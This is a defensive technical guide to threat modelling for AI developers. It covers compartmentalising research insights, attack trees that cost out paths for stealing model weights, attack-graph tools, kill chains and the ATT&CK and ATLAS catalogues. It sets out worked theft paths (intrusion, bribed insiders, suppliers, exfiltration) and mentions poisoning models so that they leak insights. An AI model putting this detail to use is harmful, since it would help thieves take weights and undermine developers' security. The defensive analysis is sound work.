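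Stolen weights give a thief one working model, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. The RAND researchers give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A thief who had learned the technique before its publication would not have gained a model, but could have made any language model they trained much more usable.

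Four properties determine how hard an insight is to protect: its size, who needs access to it, where it is recorded, and whether outsiders can infer it from the system's behaviour. Suppose the example developer has found a training method that halves the computing a model needs. The method fits on two pages. All 600 people with access to the training code can read it, and it also appears in design notes, slides and their memories. Outsiders can't detect it in the model's answers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add two properties that affect how much a thief would want the insight: how easily it transfers to other systems, and its *shelf life*, the time before it becomes obsolete or someone else discovers it.

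The researchers found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. For example, the transformer's attention mechanism, one of the ideas behind modern language models, is compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call. They also don't assign controls to types of insight, because a training recipe can exist at once as code, a document and its developers' knowledge, and each form is open to different attacks.

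Twenty experts took part in a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, ten in person and ten by submitting written answers. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. Before the workshop, participants had two weeks to judge which attacks were feasible and which defences worked. The researchers combined their yes-or-no ratings and converted them to a five-point scale. They then calculated *gap scores*, which compare an attacker's perceived capability with the perceived strength of the defences. If an attack rated 4 and the defences against it rated 2, the gap would suggest that the security level was too weak. The researchers used the gaps to adjust the security levels, then collected further comments from participants and from attendees of the Frontier Model Forum.

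If the experts only answered yes or no, a high score probably means that many of them thought an attack feasible, so the scores would not be equivalent to the probability bands in the 2024 table. The gap is the difference between two sets of opinions from the same small group, so it cannot show that a defence works. Of the 20 participants, eight specialised in security engineering or leadership, three in human-intelligence attacks and only one in AI research, so the people whose daily work the strictest levels would change most had little say in the ratings.

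Six of the study's 44 attack vectors are new since the 2024 list: poisoning a model so that it later leaks insights, former employees, *elicitation* (drawing information out of someone in apparently innocent conversation), surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, and looking over someone's shoulder. The four categories that cover running code, stealing credentials and defeating access controls shrank from 15 vectors to 10, while the category for unusual access to data and networks, which includes eavesdropping and surveillance, grew from three to nine. Physical access and human intelligence gained two vectors each, and supply chains gained one. Six additions alone don't explain these changes, so the researchers evidently merged some old vectors and split others. Overall, the list shifted from hacking towards surveillance and eavesdropping.

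Human intelligence was the participants' greatest concern. They worried particularly about employees who reveal information unintentionally in casual conversations, conference talks and social events. AI research has a culture of open discussion, and a researcher may not know which technical details the employer considers secret. Former employees may likewise not realise that what they remember is proprietary. The finding that human-intelligence threats are feasible for every attacker class probably applies to some methods more than others. An amateur with $1,000 can start a conversation at a conference but could hardly spend years training someone to get a job at the company.

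### Compartments and their cost

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose *compartmentalization*, dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it, as the main defence. Their five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, match RAND's attacker classes, and the divisions become stricter at each level from ISL2. At ISL2, managers share sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At ISL3, the company gives each compartment a codeword and a list of authorised people, and monitors information that crosses between compartments. At ISL4, encryption separates the compartments, so that even a planted employee should reach only one area of research. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and the measures also include travel restrictions and on-site living quarters.

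These divisions disrupt work more than comparable rules for weights do. Under RAND's SL2 benchmark, weights stay on servers and off laptops, which rules out many attacks and interferes little with most people's work. But insights have to reach the people who use them, and AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. The experts generally accepted that strong measures were necessary and burdensome, but disagreed about whether the benefit justified the burden for a particular organisation.

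Experts also disagreed about physical measures. Some with traditional cybersecurity backgrounds questioned whether soundproofing, shielded facilities and protection against side-channel attacks were necessary or worth the money. Those from the intelligence community mostly considered them essential against nation-states. Each group may be judging by the attacks it has seen, and state operations seldom become public.

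The difference in size between these assets supports the intelligence specialists' view. A faint signal leaking 10 bits a second from a computer would take about 25,000 years to carry the example developer's weights, but a little over two hours to carry a 10-kilobyte description of the training method. A physical leak too slow to steal the weights could therefore expose a whole method. This calculation does not show whether any attacker would go to the trouble of collecting such a signal. The disputed measures first appear at ISL4 or above, so a developer defending only against criminals and insiders can ignore the dispute.

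A developer can choose different security levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. The reverse would not work in their scheme because each insight level includes the measures for weights at the same level. They are included partly because weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them.

### One thief, two requirements

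In the earlier example, a criminal group has one employee's password. Suppose that employee can read both the weight store and the training code. The group needs more than 22 hours to send out the weights at full speed, so the developer can still stop the theft after it has begun. The developer was required to cut the link within four hours of an alarm.

The training method fits in a 10-kilobyte file, which crosses the same link in less than a thousandth of a second. The alarm goes off at 50 gigabytes, five million times the size of the file, so the transfer would not set it off, and a running total of outgoing data would not reveal it either. Once the group has opened the file, the developer has no time to respond, so the requirement has to limit who can open it.

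The formula for repeated attacks also works for people. Suppose each person who knows the method has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of leaking it each year, whether through carelessness, a stolen password or a bribe. With 600 people, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.995^600, or about 95 per cent. With 100 people it is 39 per cent. To keep it below 10 per cent, the developer could tell no more than 21 people. The 0.5 per cent is a guess, and leaks by people who share an office or a supplier are not independent, but cutting the number of people matters more here than any control on the network.

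One of the ISL3 measures offers a way for the other 579 people to keep doing their jobs. Build systems add the sensitive parts of the code only when a particular job runs, and remove them afterwards, so engineers could start a training run without reading the method that makes it efficient. The example developer might require that at most 20 people, all named on a list, can open the method's code and notes, and that a reviewer compares the list with the actual access settings every week. Staff can test this by asking a colleague who isn't on the list to try to open the code or notes.

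Such a test checks accounts, but the 600 people who have already read the method will still remember it after the company shortens the list. If 60 of them leave each year and the company replaces them before it restricts access, after three years 780 people will have known the method, and 180 of them will work elsewhere. The new requirement comes too late to do much for this method, but it would work much better for the next one if the developer drew up the list before the first presentation to colleagues.

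### Assets that nobody listed

The procedure protects only the assets that someone has listed. The example developer's list includes weights, code, insights and training data, but omits logs of customers' prompts and the model's answers. Guo and Tomlinson say that operators often have to keep such logs for security and audits, and recommend them for spotting suspicious use.

In a *distillation attack*, someone sends a model large numbers of questions and trains a cheaper model on the answers to imitate it. The developer may watch for customers who do this, but its own logs already contain the questions and answers such an attacker wants. If the example developer handles a million exchanges a day at 4 kilobytes each, one day's log is 4 gigabytes, which a thief could send out in about five and a half minutes without setting off the 50-gigabyte alarm. The 40-person limit on the weight store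 does not apply, because the logs are in another system with other readers. The analyst would not have found the logs by tracing copies of the weights.

An analyst can find some of these omissions by working through the zones and asking, for each store of data, what the company would lose if an outsider read, changed or deleted it. This would reveal the logs in the management zone. The analyst can also list everything that each account can read. Both methods would miss assets that aren't held on any system, such as a researcher's knowledge of which experiments failed, which could save a rival months of work.

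The asset list itself is also missing from the list. From a complete list, a thief could learn what the company values, where each copy is and who can open it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recognise a version of this problem at ISL3, where they treat the key that links codewords to the contents of compartments as sensitive. The example developer should include the list as an asset and let fewer people read it than can read any other asset on it.

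### Ranking assets whose value is unknown

Controls cost money and slow people down, so a developer has to decide which assets get the strictest ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues decline to make that choice or to quantify the effect of any theft. They leave both to each organisation, which may not know the answers either.

Suppose that training the example developer's model cost $100 million, nearly all of it for computing. A thief who takes the weights saves up to that amount. The training method halves the computing needed, so a thief who takes it saves about $50 million on each training run of the same size. The method is therefore worth more than the weights if the thief completes more than two such runs before rivals discover it independently. The developer can't know in advance how many runs there will be, so it can't be sure which asset to rank first.

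The value of a stolen asset also depends on the thief. A rival developer with its own data centre could use both a stolen model and the method for training it. A criminal group without a data centre could rent machines to run the model, but would have to sell the training method to someone able to use it. A single ranked list of assets therefore assumes a particular attacker, even in a threat modeling method that starts with the asset. Measuring value by what the thief saves also leaves out harm to everyone else, and some insights might make dangerous capabilities easier to reach without being worth much commercially.

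An uncertain ranking of assets matters less for the cheaper measures. In Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' account, ISL1 and ISL2 mostly extend ordinary business security, and a company can justify them without estimating each asset's value. ISL4 and ISL5 could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting and years of preparation, so the developer needs to know which assets, if any, justify that protection. It could review restrictions on the training method perhaps every six months and lift them once rivals have published something equivalent. The weights need a different review, since a thief may still want an old model after it has been replaced.

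## Attack trees and attack graphs

Stealing the example developer's weights takes more than one step, but RAND's scores rate each vector separately. An *attack path* is the sequence of vectors an attacker uses to reach the asset. An analyst maps these paths by hand in an *attack tree*, starting from the attacker's goal. An *attack graph* shows similar information, but software usually generates it from a description of the company's network.

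### Goals, steps and values

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) puts the attacker's goal at the top of a diagram, called the root, and the ways of achieving it below. Each of these becomes a smaller goal with its own branches, which end in *leaves*, steps that the analyst does not divide further. For example, a thief can open a safe by picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting through the metal or arranging beforehand for it to be installed badly. Any one of these is enough, so the root is an *OR node*. To overhear the combination, the thief must both listen in on the owner and get the owner to say the numbers, so that goal is an *AND node*, which needs every step below it.

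The analyst then gives each leaf a value, such as a cost or a probability, and calculates the value of each node above, up to the root. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, since the attacker needs only one, and an AND node costs the sum of its steps. The probability of completing an AND node is the product of the probabilities of its steps, if they are independent. At an OR node, an attacker who picks one branch has that branch's probability of success, while one who tries every branch has a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…, which is the formula for repeated attempts with a different *p* each time.

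Schneier did not formally define what an attack tree means. Mantel and Probst (2019) note that researchers criticised this ambiguity, but consider the criticism out of date because later work supplied the definitions. *Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk, 2005) defines a tree as the collection of attacks it allows, where each attack is a list of leaves that together achieve the goal. How the analyst groups the leaves does not change this collection, so two analysts can draw different trees that describe the same attacks. A sound rule for passing values up the tree should give both analysts the same answer.

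A *cut set* is a set of steps such that the developer closes every path by blocking all of them. In a useful cut set, leaving any step unblocked would leave a path open. In fault trees, the older diagrams of equipment failure that inspired attack trees, the same term means nearly the opposite, a combination of events that causes the failure.

### A tree for copying the weights

The attacker's goal, at the root of the tree, is to get a copy of the example developer's weights outside the company. Suppose the analyst finds three ways to gain read access to the weight store, each followed by the same exfiltration step. Each leaf lists the attacker's cost and the probability that the step succeeds if the earlier steps have succeeded. The figures are invented, and a later section covers sources of real cost figures.

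- **Copy the weights** (AND)
  - **Gain read access to the store** (OR)
    - Remote intrusion (AND)
      - Get a foothold in the network: $50,000, 0.6
      - Reach the store from there: $300,000, 0.3
    - Recruit an insider who has read access: $400,000, 0.2
    - Supplier (AND)
      - Compromise the supplier: $100,000, 0.5
      - Reach the store from there: $200,000, 0.3
  - **Move the file out**: $100,000, 0.4

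Each way of gaining access, combined with exfiltration, makes one path.

| Path | Cost | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Remote intrusion | $450,000 | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 7.2% |
| Insider | $500,000 | 0.2 × 0.4 = 8.0% |
| Supplier | $400,000 | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 6.0% |

The cheapest path, through the supplier, costs $400,000 but is the least likely to succeed. An analyst would therefore worry about suppliers if they considered only cost, and about insiders if they considered only the probability of success.

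Suppose the attacker tries all three branches. If the analyst treats the three paths as independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.928 × 0.92 × 0.94, or 19.7 per cent. But this counts the exfiltration step three times, as if an attacker who failed to get the file out after entering through a supplier would have a fresh chance after bribing an employee. If the same defence applies each time, the analyst should count it once. The chance of gaining access by at least one branch is 1 − 0.82 × 0.80 × 0.85, or 44.2 per cent, and multiplying this by the 0.4 chance of exfiltration gives 17.7 per cent.

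Mauw and Oostdijk explain why the answers differ. Values pass up the tree correctly only if the rules are distributive, meaning that combining a step with a choice between branches gives the same result as combining it with each branch and then choosing. The rules for cost are distributive. Adding $100,000 to the cheapest way in gives $400,000, and so does choosing the cheapest of the three complete paths. The rule for the chance that at least one branch succeeds is not distributive, unless the shared step is certain or impossible.

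The error is only two percentage points here, but it grows with the number of branches. With 20 ways in, each with a 0.2 chance of success, and the same exfiltration step, treating the paths as independent would give 81 per cent. The correct figure is 40 per cent, because the theft cannot be more likely to succeed than the exfiltration step.

Calculated costs can also be wrong if a single attack uses the same step twice. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021) gives a small example with two requirements. The attacker can meet the first with a step that costs 3 or one that costs 1, and the second with that same step costing 1 or another costing 4. Passing costs up the tree gives a total of 2, but the true cost is 1 because the attacker needs the shared step only once. In the same way, a developer would overestimate the cost of an attack that used a stolen administrator's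 account both to open the store and to switch off its logs.

### From the tree to a requirement

The developer can now change one value at a time and recalculate the chance of theft.

| Change | Chance of theft |
|---|---|
| None | 17.7% |
| Halve the chance of either step in the supplier branch | 15.7% |
| Halve the chance of either step in the remote branch | 15.2% |
| Halve the chance of recruiting an insider | 14.9% |
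| Remove the insider branch altogether | 12.1% |
| Halve the chance of exfiltration | 8.8% |

Exfiltration is on every path, so it is a cut set by itself. Any cut set without it must include at least three steps: one from the remote branch, one from the supplier branch, and the recruitment of an insider. A company with 40 people who can read the weights could not be sure that none of them is corrupt, and even ruling that out would reduce the risk less than halving the likelihood of exfiltration.

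The requirement might therefore be that any intruder or employee who can already read the weights has at most a one in five chance of getting a full copy out of the company's systems. A *red team*, testers hired to attack an organisation as a real adversary would, could check this by starting with read access to a dummy file and trying to get a copy out.

The requirement has to be worded to cover drives as well as the outbound link, because the exfiltration step is shared only if one defence covers every way out. Suppose a requirement for the link alone lowers the network route to 0.2 and leaves the drive route at 0.4. With separate exits, the total falls from 19.2 per cent to 13.6 per cent, a much smaller gain than the table shows.

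The tree also shows how an attacker would respond to a new defence. In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack on the safe that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe. If the owner paid the employee enough to raise the price of a bribe to $80,000, the cost of the cheapest attack would rise only to $60,000, because the thief would turn to threats. If the cost of compromising one of the example developer's suppliers rose by $400,000 to $500,000, the cheapest path to the weights would cost only $50,000 more, because the thief would switch to remote intrusion. Adding $400,000 to the cost of exfiltration instead would raise the cost of every path by that amount.

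A defender can also add a step to the shared part of the tree, so that every path needs it. The hardware that *AI Security Priorities* proposes for holding weights would add such a step, because a thief who reached the machines would still have to defeat it. If the thief had an even chance of doing so, the total would again be 8.8 per cent. According to the paper, such hardware should leave attackers far fewer ways in.

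The 17.7 per cent chance of success applies only to an attacker who can pay to try all three branches. That costs $1.15 million, more than the $1 million that RAND allows an OC3 operation. An OC3 attacker who sets aside the full cost of each branch in advance could afford the remote and insider branches, which together cost $850,000 and give a 13.8 per cent chance of success. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) gives methods for calculating such trade-offs between cost and probability across a whole tree. A developer that wants to stop one class of attacker can use them to find the highest chance of success that class can achieve within its budget.

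### Adding the defender's moves

The worked tree shows only the attacker's steps, and the developer's controls are reflected only in the numbers. *Attack–Defense Trees*, by Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, makes the controls explicit by allowing defensive measures as nodes at any level of the tree. Further nodes can show the attacker's actions against those measures.

Suppose the example developer adds an alarm that stops half of all exfiltration attempts, which cuts the chance of that step succeeding from 0.4 to 0.2. If an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of disabling the alarm first, it stops only 35 per cent of attempts, so the chance of exfiltration is 0.26 and the chance of theft is 11.5 per cent instead of 8.8. The developer needs a further requirement, perhaps that nobody who can read the weights can also change the alarm's settings.

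Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, applied attack-defence trees to a healthcare assistant built on a large language model, with one tree for each of three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking patients' records and disrupting the service. On each path, they separated the access an attacker needs beforehand from the attack itself, which shows whether a control keeps attackers away from the system or makes it harder to exploit. Controls in their trees make a step harder but do not remove it.

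They scored each leaf with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale for the severity of software flaws. Then they recalculated the paths for several packages of controls with different costs. Hacking, attacks on the model and manipulative prompts often followed a few dominant paths with shared choke points, much as the example developer's paths meet at exfiltration. This result comes from one modelled system, so it is a reason to look for choke points but doesn't show that every AI system has them.

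### Generating the graph from a network

Schneier's method depends on people to think of every attack path. In 2002, red teams mostly produced attack graphs by hand too, a process that Sheyner and colleagues considered tedious, prone to error and impractical beyond about a hundred nodes. Their paper introduced software to generate the graphs. Longstaff and Wing (2004) included the paper in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*, a report to the US Air Force.

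The analyst describes the machines, the connections between them and their known weaknesses, then lists the steps an attacker can take. Each step has conditions, such as a connection to a vulnerable machine, and effects, such as control of that machine. The analyst also writes a safety rule, for example that an intruder never gains full control of the database machine. Software then finds every sequence of steps in this model that breaks the rule and joins the sequences into a graph, in which every path ends in a violation.

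The researchers' *critical set* is a cut set. They proved that finding the smallest one is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large graph. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* equates the task with the minimum hitting set problem, which is to choose the fewest items so that every group in a given collection contains at least one of them. Here the groups are the attack paths and the items are the steps to block. The paper offers a greedy method, which builds up an answer one choice at a time, with a proven limit on how far its answer can be from the best.

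Sheyner and colleagues also used their graph to compare defences. In their example, an intruder's best plan was to take over one machine and attack the second from there, because the alarm system did not monitor traffic between the two. The intruder had a 20 per cent chance of succeeding undetected. Monitoring that traffic cut the chance to 2.5 per cent, while a monitor on the target machine cut it only to 16 per cent. The researchers had "arbitrarily assigned" the underlying chances of detection, so the exact figures mean little, but the graph did reveal the unmonitored connection.

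The software slowed sharply as the network and the number of attack steps grew. A network with two target machines and four kinds of attack step took about five seconds. With two more machines and four more kinds of step, the graph had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 connections and took two hours, of which the search itself took only five minutes. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* expressed doubt that the technique could handle a realistic set of attack steps on even a modest network.

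*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) avoids the problem by assuming that gaining access to one machine never makes it harder to attack another. It then only has to work out what the attacker can eventually reach, and can ignore the order of the steps. It combines scans of each machine with firewall rules, user accounts and a policy on who may read what. It analysed an artificial network of 2,000 machines in under 16 seconds, excluding the scans.

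MulVAL's creators also ran it on part of a real network with 700 users. The workstations had four known flaws, but only one let an outsider reach users' files. The other three required an account on the machine. The administrators trusted all account holders, so they fixed only the flaw open to outsiders, which avoided restarting machines that people were using. An AI developer worried about insiders could not make the same choice, because its policy would have to treat some account holders as possible attackers.

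MulVAL's assumption also makes it poorly suited to analysing exfiltration. An attacker who sets off an alarm, such as the example developer's alarm on outgoing volume, may lose access, so an extra step can leave the attacker worse off. MulVAL would report only whether an attacker could read the weights. The 2005 version also could not handle flaws that leak data without giving the attacker control of a machine, which are a concern when the asset is a file. Ou and colleagues reported that it covered 84 per cent of the flaws recorded for one version of Linux.

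### Recent uses on AI systems and their infrastructure

Developers often run AI and other large computing jobs on clusters managed by Kubernetes, a program that spreads work across many machines. *Does Runtime Topology Context Improve LLM-Generated Kubernetes Security Patches?* (2026) describes two ways of drawing attack graphs for these clusters. KubeHound, an existing tool, works from saved copies of the cluster's configuration. The paper's tool, KuTIE, builds the graph from counts of the requests that services send each other, so its paths reflect real use. A thief can also use a connection that the configuration permits but no service has used, which a graph based on traffic would leave out. The example developer would want both kinds of graph for its weight store.

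The same paper notes that people must write MulVAL's rules by hand for each environment. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting. Towards Neuro-Symbolic Vulnerability Hunting* (2026) has language models draft the rules, which MulVAL uses to build a graph for an AI agent that tests systems for weaknesses. The method limits the graph to goals relevant to the services found, which keeps it small but makes it less complete. A drafting error could matter a great deal, because one missing rule removes every path that depends on it.

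*MATRA* (2026) applies attack trees to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. The analyst starts from a harmful outcome, works out what an attacker would have to achieve to cause it, picks techniques from public threat catalogues, and finds where each technique could enter the system. These trees and graphs show that the method suits AI systems, but none of them has the theft of a leading developer's weights as its goal, so they don't provide values for the leaves of the example developer's tree.

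Attack trees and attack graphs suit different stages of a project. Nagaraja and Bahsi point out that attack graphs need detailed configurations, which are often available only late in development or after a system is running. A developer planning a new data centre has no configuration to scan, but can draw an attack tree from the design.

### Branches that nobody drew

Schneier accepted that analysts may forget an attack, and suggested passing the tree to other people and revising it over several months. One omission can make the tree's result wrong. The example tree assumes that every copy of the weights is in the store, but in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that weights are sometimes still kept on researchers' own hardware.

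Suppose one engineer keeps a full copy on a workstation, and a thief could steal the machine for $80,000 with a 10 per cent chance of success. The cheapest path would then cost $80,000 instead of $400,000 and would bypass the exfiltration step, so that step would no longer be a cut set. The overall chance of theft would be 25.9 per cent. Halving the chance of exfiltration would reduce it to 18.0 per cent, not the 8.8 per cent in the developer's report. The tree is accurate only if no copies exist outside the store, so the developer should make that a requirement too and search for stray copies.

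Software helps with some omissions. Ou and colleagues had MulVAL add an imaginary flaw to each program in turn and check whether the policy still held. For 1,000 machines running 20 programs, testing every single flaw took 12 seconds and testing every pair took 273 seconds. This method covers unknown flaws in known programs, but not a workstation missing from the inventory or an employee who takes a bribe, unless someone has added them to the model.

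The example developer can do something similar by hand, setting each leaf's chance to 1 in turn to see what happens if that defence fails. The chance of theft rises to 44 per cent if exfiltration controls fail, and to 40 per cent if the attacker is sure of recruiting an insider. No single failure makes theft certain, but those two together do, so they are the pair of defences that most needs to be independent, for instance by having different people run them.

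### Leaf values that nobody measured

The worked tree's inputs are guesses, so its output can't be more reliable than they are. The total would be 3.5 per cent if every probability in the tree were half as large, and 43 per cent if every one were one and a half times as large. Reporting 17.7 per cent to a board without that range would be misleading.

Leaf values also depend on the attacker. The cost estimates in O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, an extract from a book on server security, assume that the attacker hires people for each task. The extract notes that a skilled attacker's costs might be very different and time could be a better measure. The same is true for a state agency that already employs the people it needs. Technology also changes leaf values. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) argues that compressing weights can make exfiltration easier, so the 0.4 for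 that step may be out of date.

Analysts can estimate some values from past attacks. *Human-AI Collaboration in Cloud Security* (2025) re-estimates the probabilities in a cloud system's attack graph at fixed intervals from recent attacks. This works for common events, such as attempts to get a foothold by deceiving staff, but not for steps that nobody has observed, because the usual method, maximum likelihood, would assign zero probability to a step that had never succeeded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed thefts of model weights, so analysts have little data for the later steps on the example developer's paths.

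CVSS scores are an imperfect substitute. Nagaraja and Bahsi had to make assumptions to score attacks on language models that match no catalogued software flaw. They also cite research showing that CVSS barely distinguishes between such attacks when analysts score them one at a time. They reply that differences emerge when analysts score whole paths, but the path scores are still calculated from the same leaf scores.

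A better answer is *sensitivity analysis*, which tests whether the decision would change if the values were wrong. The example developer needs to decide whether to work on exfiltration or insiders first, and it can do that without knowing the exact chance of theft (17.7 per cent). Halving the chance of exfiltration halves the total, whatever the other values are. With the other branches unchanged, removing the insider branch would reduce the total more only if the chance of recruiting an insider were above about 43 per cent, more than twice the estimate. The developer can argue about whether bribery is that easy without agreeing on any other value.

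Analysts can also use the tree without probabilities. Suppose they grade each leaf by the weakest of RAND's attacker classes that could plausibly manage it: OC1 for the foothold, OC2 for compromising a supplier and for exfiltration, and OC3 for reaching the store and for recruiting an insider. An AND node takes the highest grade among its steps, and an OR node takes the lowest among its branches. All three paths are then graded OC3. If the developer made reaching the store an OC4 task, the root would stay at OC3 because the insider already has access. If it made exfiltration an OC4 task, the root would rise to OC4. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues showed that counting a shared step twice doesn't change the result under rules like these, since the highest of two identical grades is the same grade.

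Scoring a chain of attack steps by its hardest step makes a long chain look no harder than that one step. Three independent steps, each with a 25 per cent chance of success, would each score 2 on RAND's scale, and so would the whole chain, but an attacker would complete all three less than 2 per cent of the time.

### Steps that succeed or fail together

Multiplying 0.6 by 0.3 for the remote branch assumes that thieves who get a foothold are no more likely than others to be able to reach the store. In practice, those who get a foothold are probably more skilled. In the extreme case, every thief able to reach the store can also get the foothold. The branch's probability is then 0.3 instead of 0.18, and the total rises from 17.7 to 21.0 per cent.

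Dependence between branches has the opposite effect. The remote and supplier branches may rely on the same flaw in the store's access control. If they succeed or fail together at that point, the total falls to 15.7 per cent. More importantly, the developer could then close every path with two measures instead of three, by securing that access control and preventing the recruitment of insiders. Attackers can also combine steps from different branches, which a later section examines.

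Both effects are small compared with the uncertainty in the leaf values. They would matter more in a tree where many branches relied on one control, such as a single login system. An analyst who treated those branches as separate defences would count the same control many times.

### Trees that outgrow the analyst

Exact calculations become slow as trees grow. Jürgenson and Willemson calculated an attacker's best expected outcome from trees with several values on each leaf, and found that the computation grows exponentially with the number of leaves. The attacker can attempt any combination of steps, so the example tree's six leaves give 64 combinations, while 40 leaves would give more than a trillion. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues proved that even finding a minimal attack is NP-hard when branches share steps.

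They also showed that if a part of the tree connects to the rest only at its top, the analyst can reduce the work by solving that part separately and replacing it with a single value. The calculation of 17.7 per cent did this by finding the chance of access first and then multiplying it by the chance of exfiltration. In 2022, the researchers still had no efficient method for trees that have both shared steps and a fixed order of steps, which is common in theft. The order doesn't affect the example's probabilities, but it would affect an estimate of how long the theft takes.

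According to Schneier, dividing a tree also lets a specialist build the part for one system, so that other analysts need only its final value. The example developer could ask each supplier for such a value, although a supplier has little reason to report a high chance of being compromised.

Large data centres are also easier to model when many of their machines are alike. Ou and colleagues suggested treating each group of similar machines as one, so that a network of 12,000 machines might need only 12 entries. They had not worked out when this is safe, and it fails if one machine in a group is different. To use it on an AI data centre with thousands of nearly identical servers, an analyst would have to confirm that none of them has an extra account, an old version of the software or a forgotten copy of the weights.

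## Kill chains and catalogues of known attacker techniques

An attack tree contains only the attacks its analyst thought of, which is why the example developer's tree omitted the copy on a workstation. Records of past attacks can reveal some of the attacks an analyst missed. A *kill chain* divides an attack into stages, and public catalogues list the methods attackers have used at each stage. An analyst can check a company's defences against either.

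### The seven stages of an intrusion

Armed forces call the steps between finding a target and striking it a "kill chain" because a failure at any step stops the strike. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) applied the idea to computer intrusions in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. They worked at Lockheed Martin, a US defence contractor, and faced well-funded groups that returned to the same targets for years. They thought ordinary incident response began too late, after the break-in, and relied on the mistaken assumption that the intruder had used a flaw the company could have fixed.

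Their kill chain has seven stages. The table puts their examples of defences into plainer words.

| Stage | What the attacker does | Ways to detect it | Ways to block it | Ways to hinder or mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target and chooses whom to approach | Records of website visits | Firewall rules | None listed |
| Weaponization | Hides malicious code in a file, such as a document | Network monitoring | Network intrusion prevention | None listed |
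| Delivery | Sends the file by email, website or USB drive | Alert staff | Web filter | Virus scanning in transit, delayed delivery |
| Exploitation | Gets the code to run, through a flaw or a deceived user | Monitoring on the machine | Software updates | Memory protection |
| Installation | Leaves a back door on the machine | Monitoring on the machine | Confining programs to part of the system | Antivirus software |
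| Command and control | Directs the back door from outside | Network monitoring | Firewall rules | Intrusion prevention, slowed connections, false addresses |
| Actions on objectives | Takes or damages data, or moves to other machines | Audit logs | None listed | Traffic limits, decoy systems |

The original table has six columns of defensive action: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. Hutchins and colleagues filled 22 of its 42 cells and left the "destroy" column empty. They also listed nothing under "deny" for the last stage, since they wanted to stop intruders earlier. A company can fill in the same table with its own measures and ask whether each empty cell matters. The example developer cannot leave the "deny" cell for the last stage empty, because the 40 people who can already read its weights start at that stage. A short list of permitted destinations for outgoing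 data would fill it.

The central claim of the kill chain model is that one working defence at any stage stops the attack. This holds for a single attack path, but a blocked attacker may have another. Hutchins and colleagues also argue that attackers who come back reuse tools because new ones cost money, so a defender who has studied earlier attempts can recognise the next one even if part of it is new.

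Lockheed Martin's evidence for the kill chain is three emails sent to people at the company in March 2009. The first two carried PDF files that exploited a known flaw that its maker had not yet fixed. The third, almost three weeks later, carried a PowerPoint file that exploited a flaw unknown even to Microsoft, which published a fix only in May, so software updates could not have stopped it. But the attacker had sent it through the same internet address as the second email, and the back door inside was identical to the earlier ones, so the company recognised and blocked it. The case shows that a defence can stop an attack that uses an unknown flaw, but not how often, because the company chose the example and could count only the attempts it noticed.

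Hutchins and colleagues conclude that persistence is a liability for the attacker, but this depends on whether the attacker reuses anything and whether the defender studies blocked attempts as closely as successful ones. A company that deletes a suspicious email without examining it learns very little. If attempts are independent and each has a 3 per cent chance of going unnoticed, there is about a 46 per cent chance that at least one of 20 attempts will. But if the defender learns enough from each failed attempt to halve the next one's chance, the total never exceeds about 6 per cent, however often the attacker tries.

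The stages fit an intruder who arrives by email and installs software. A thief with a stolen password may not need a malicious file, a flaw or a back door, and so may never encounter the defences in the middle rows. The last stage also combines searching the network, reaching the weight store and moving the file out, which are most of the steps in the example developer's tree. RAND's vectors cover only part of such a chain, so an analyst who wants more detail about attack methods needs a catalogue.

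### ATT&CK and ATLAS

The most widely used catalogue is ATT&CK, which the US non-profit research organisation MITRE (2026) describes as based on real-world observations. Its *tactics* are attackers' aims at each point in an operation, such as getting in or stealing passwords. Its *techniques* are ways of achieving those aims, and many have more specific *sub-techniques*. Each technique's entry links to the groups that have used it and to *mitigations*, measures that make it harder to use.

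The current version of MITRE ATT&CK, version 20, was released on 13 October 2026. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the part that covers ordinary company networks has 15 tactics, 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques, 178 groups and 44 mitigations. It also has 703 *detection strategies*, almost one for each of the 706 techniques and sub-techniques. A detection strategy is a general approach to spotting a technique, while an *analytic* gives the logic for a particular platform, such as Windows (SecurityWeek, 2025). The 44 mitigations have to be broad to cover 706 entries, so a developer still has to work out what each one means for a system that stores model weights.

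MITRE's other catalogue, ATLAS, covers attacks on AI systems. Release 2026.07 contains 16 tactics, 14 of which correspond to tactics in ATT&CK (MITRE, 2026). The other two are AI Model Access, which ranges from sending questions to a model to knowing its internals, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as poisoning a model or training an imitation of it. *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the training site CyberDefenders, counts about 101 techniques in the May release, or 170 with sub-techniques, and 57 case studies. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, counts 35 mitigations.

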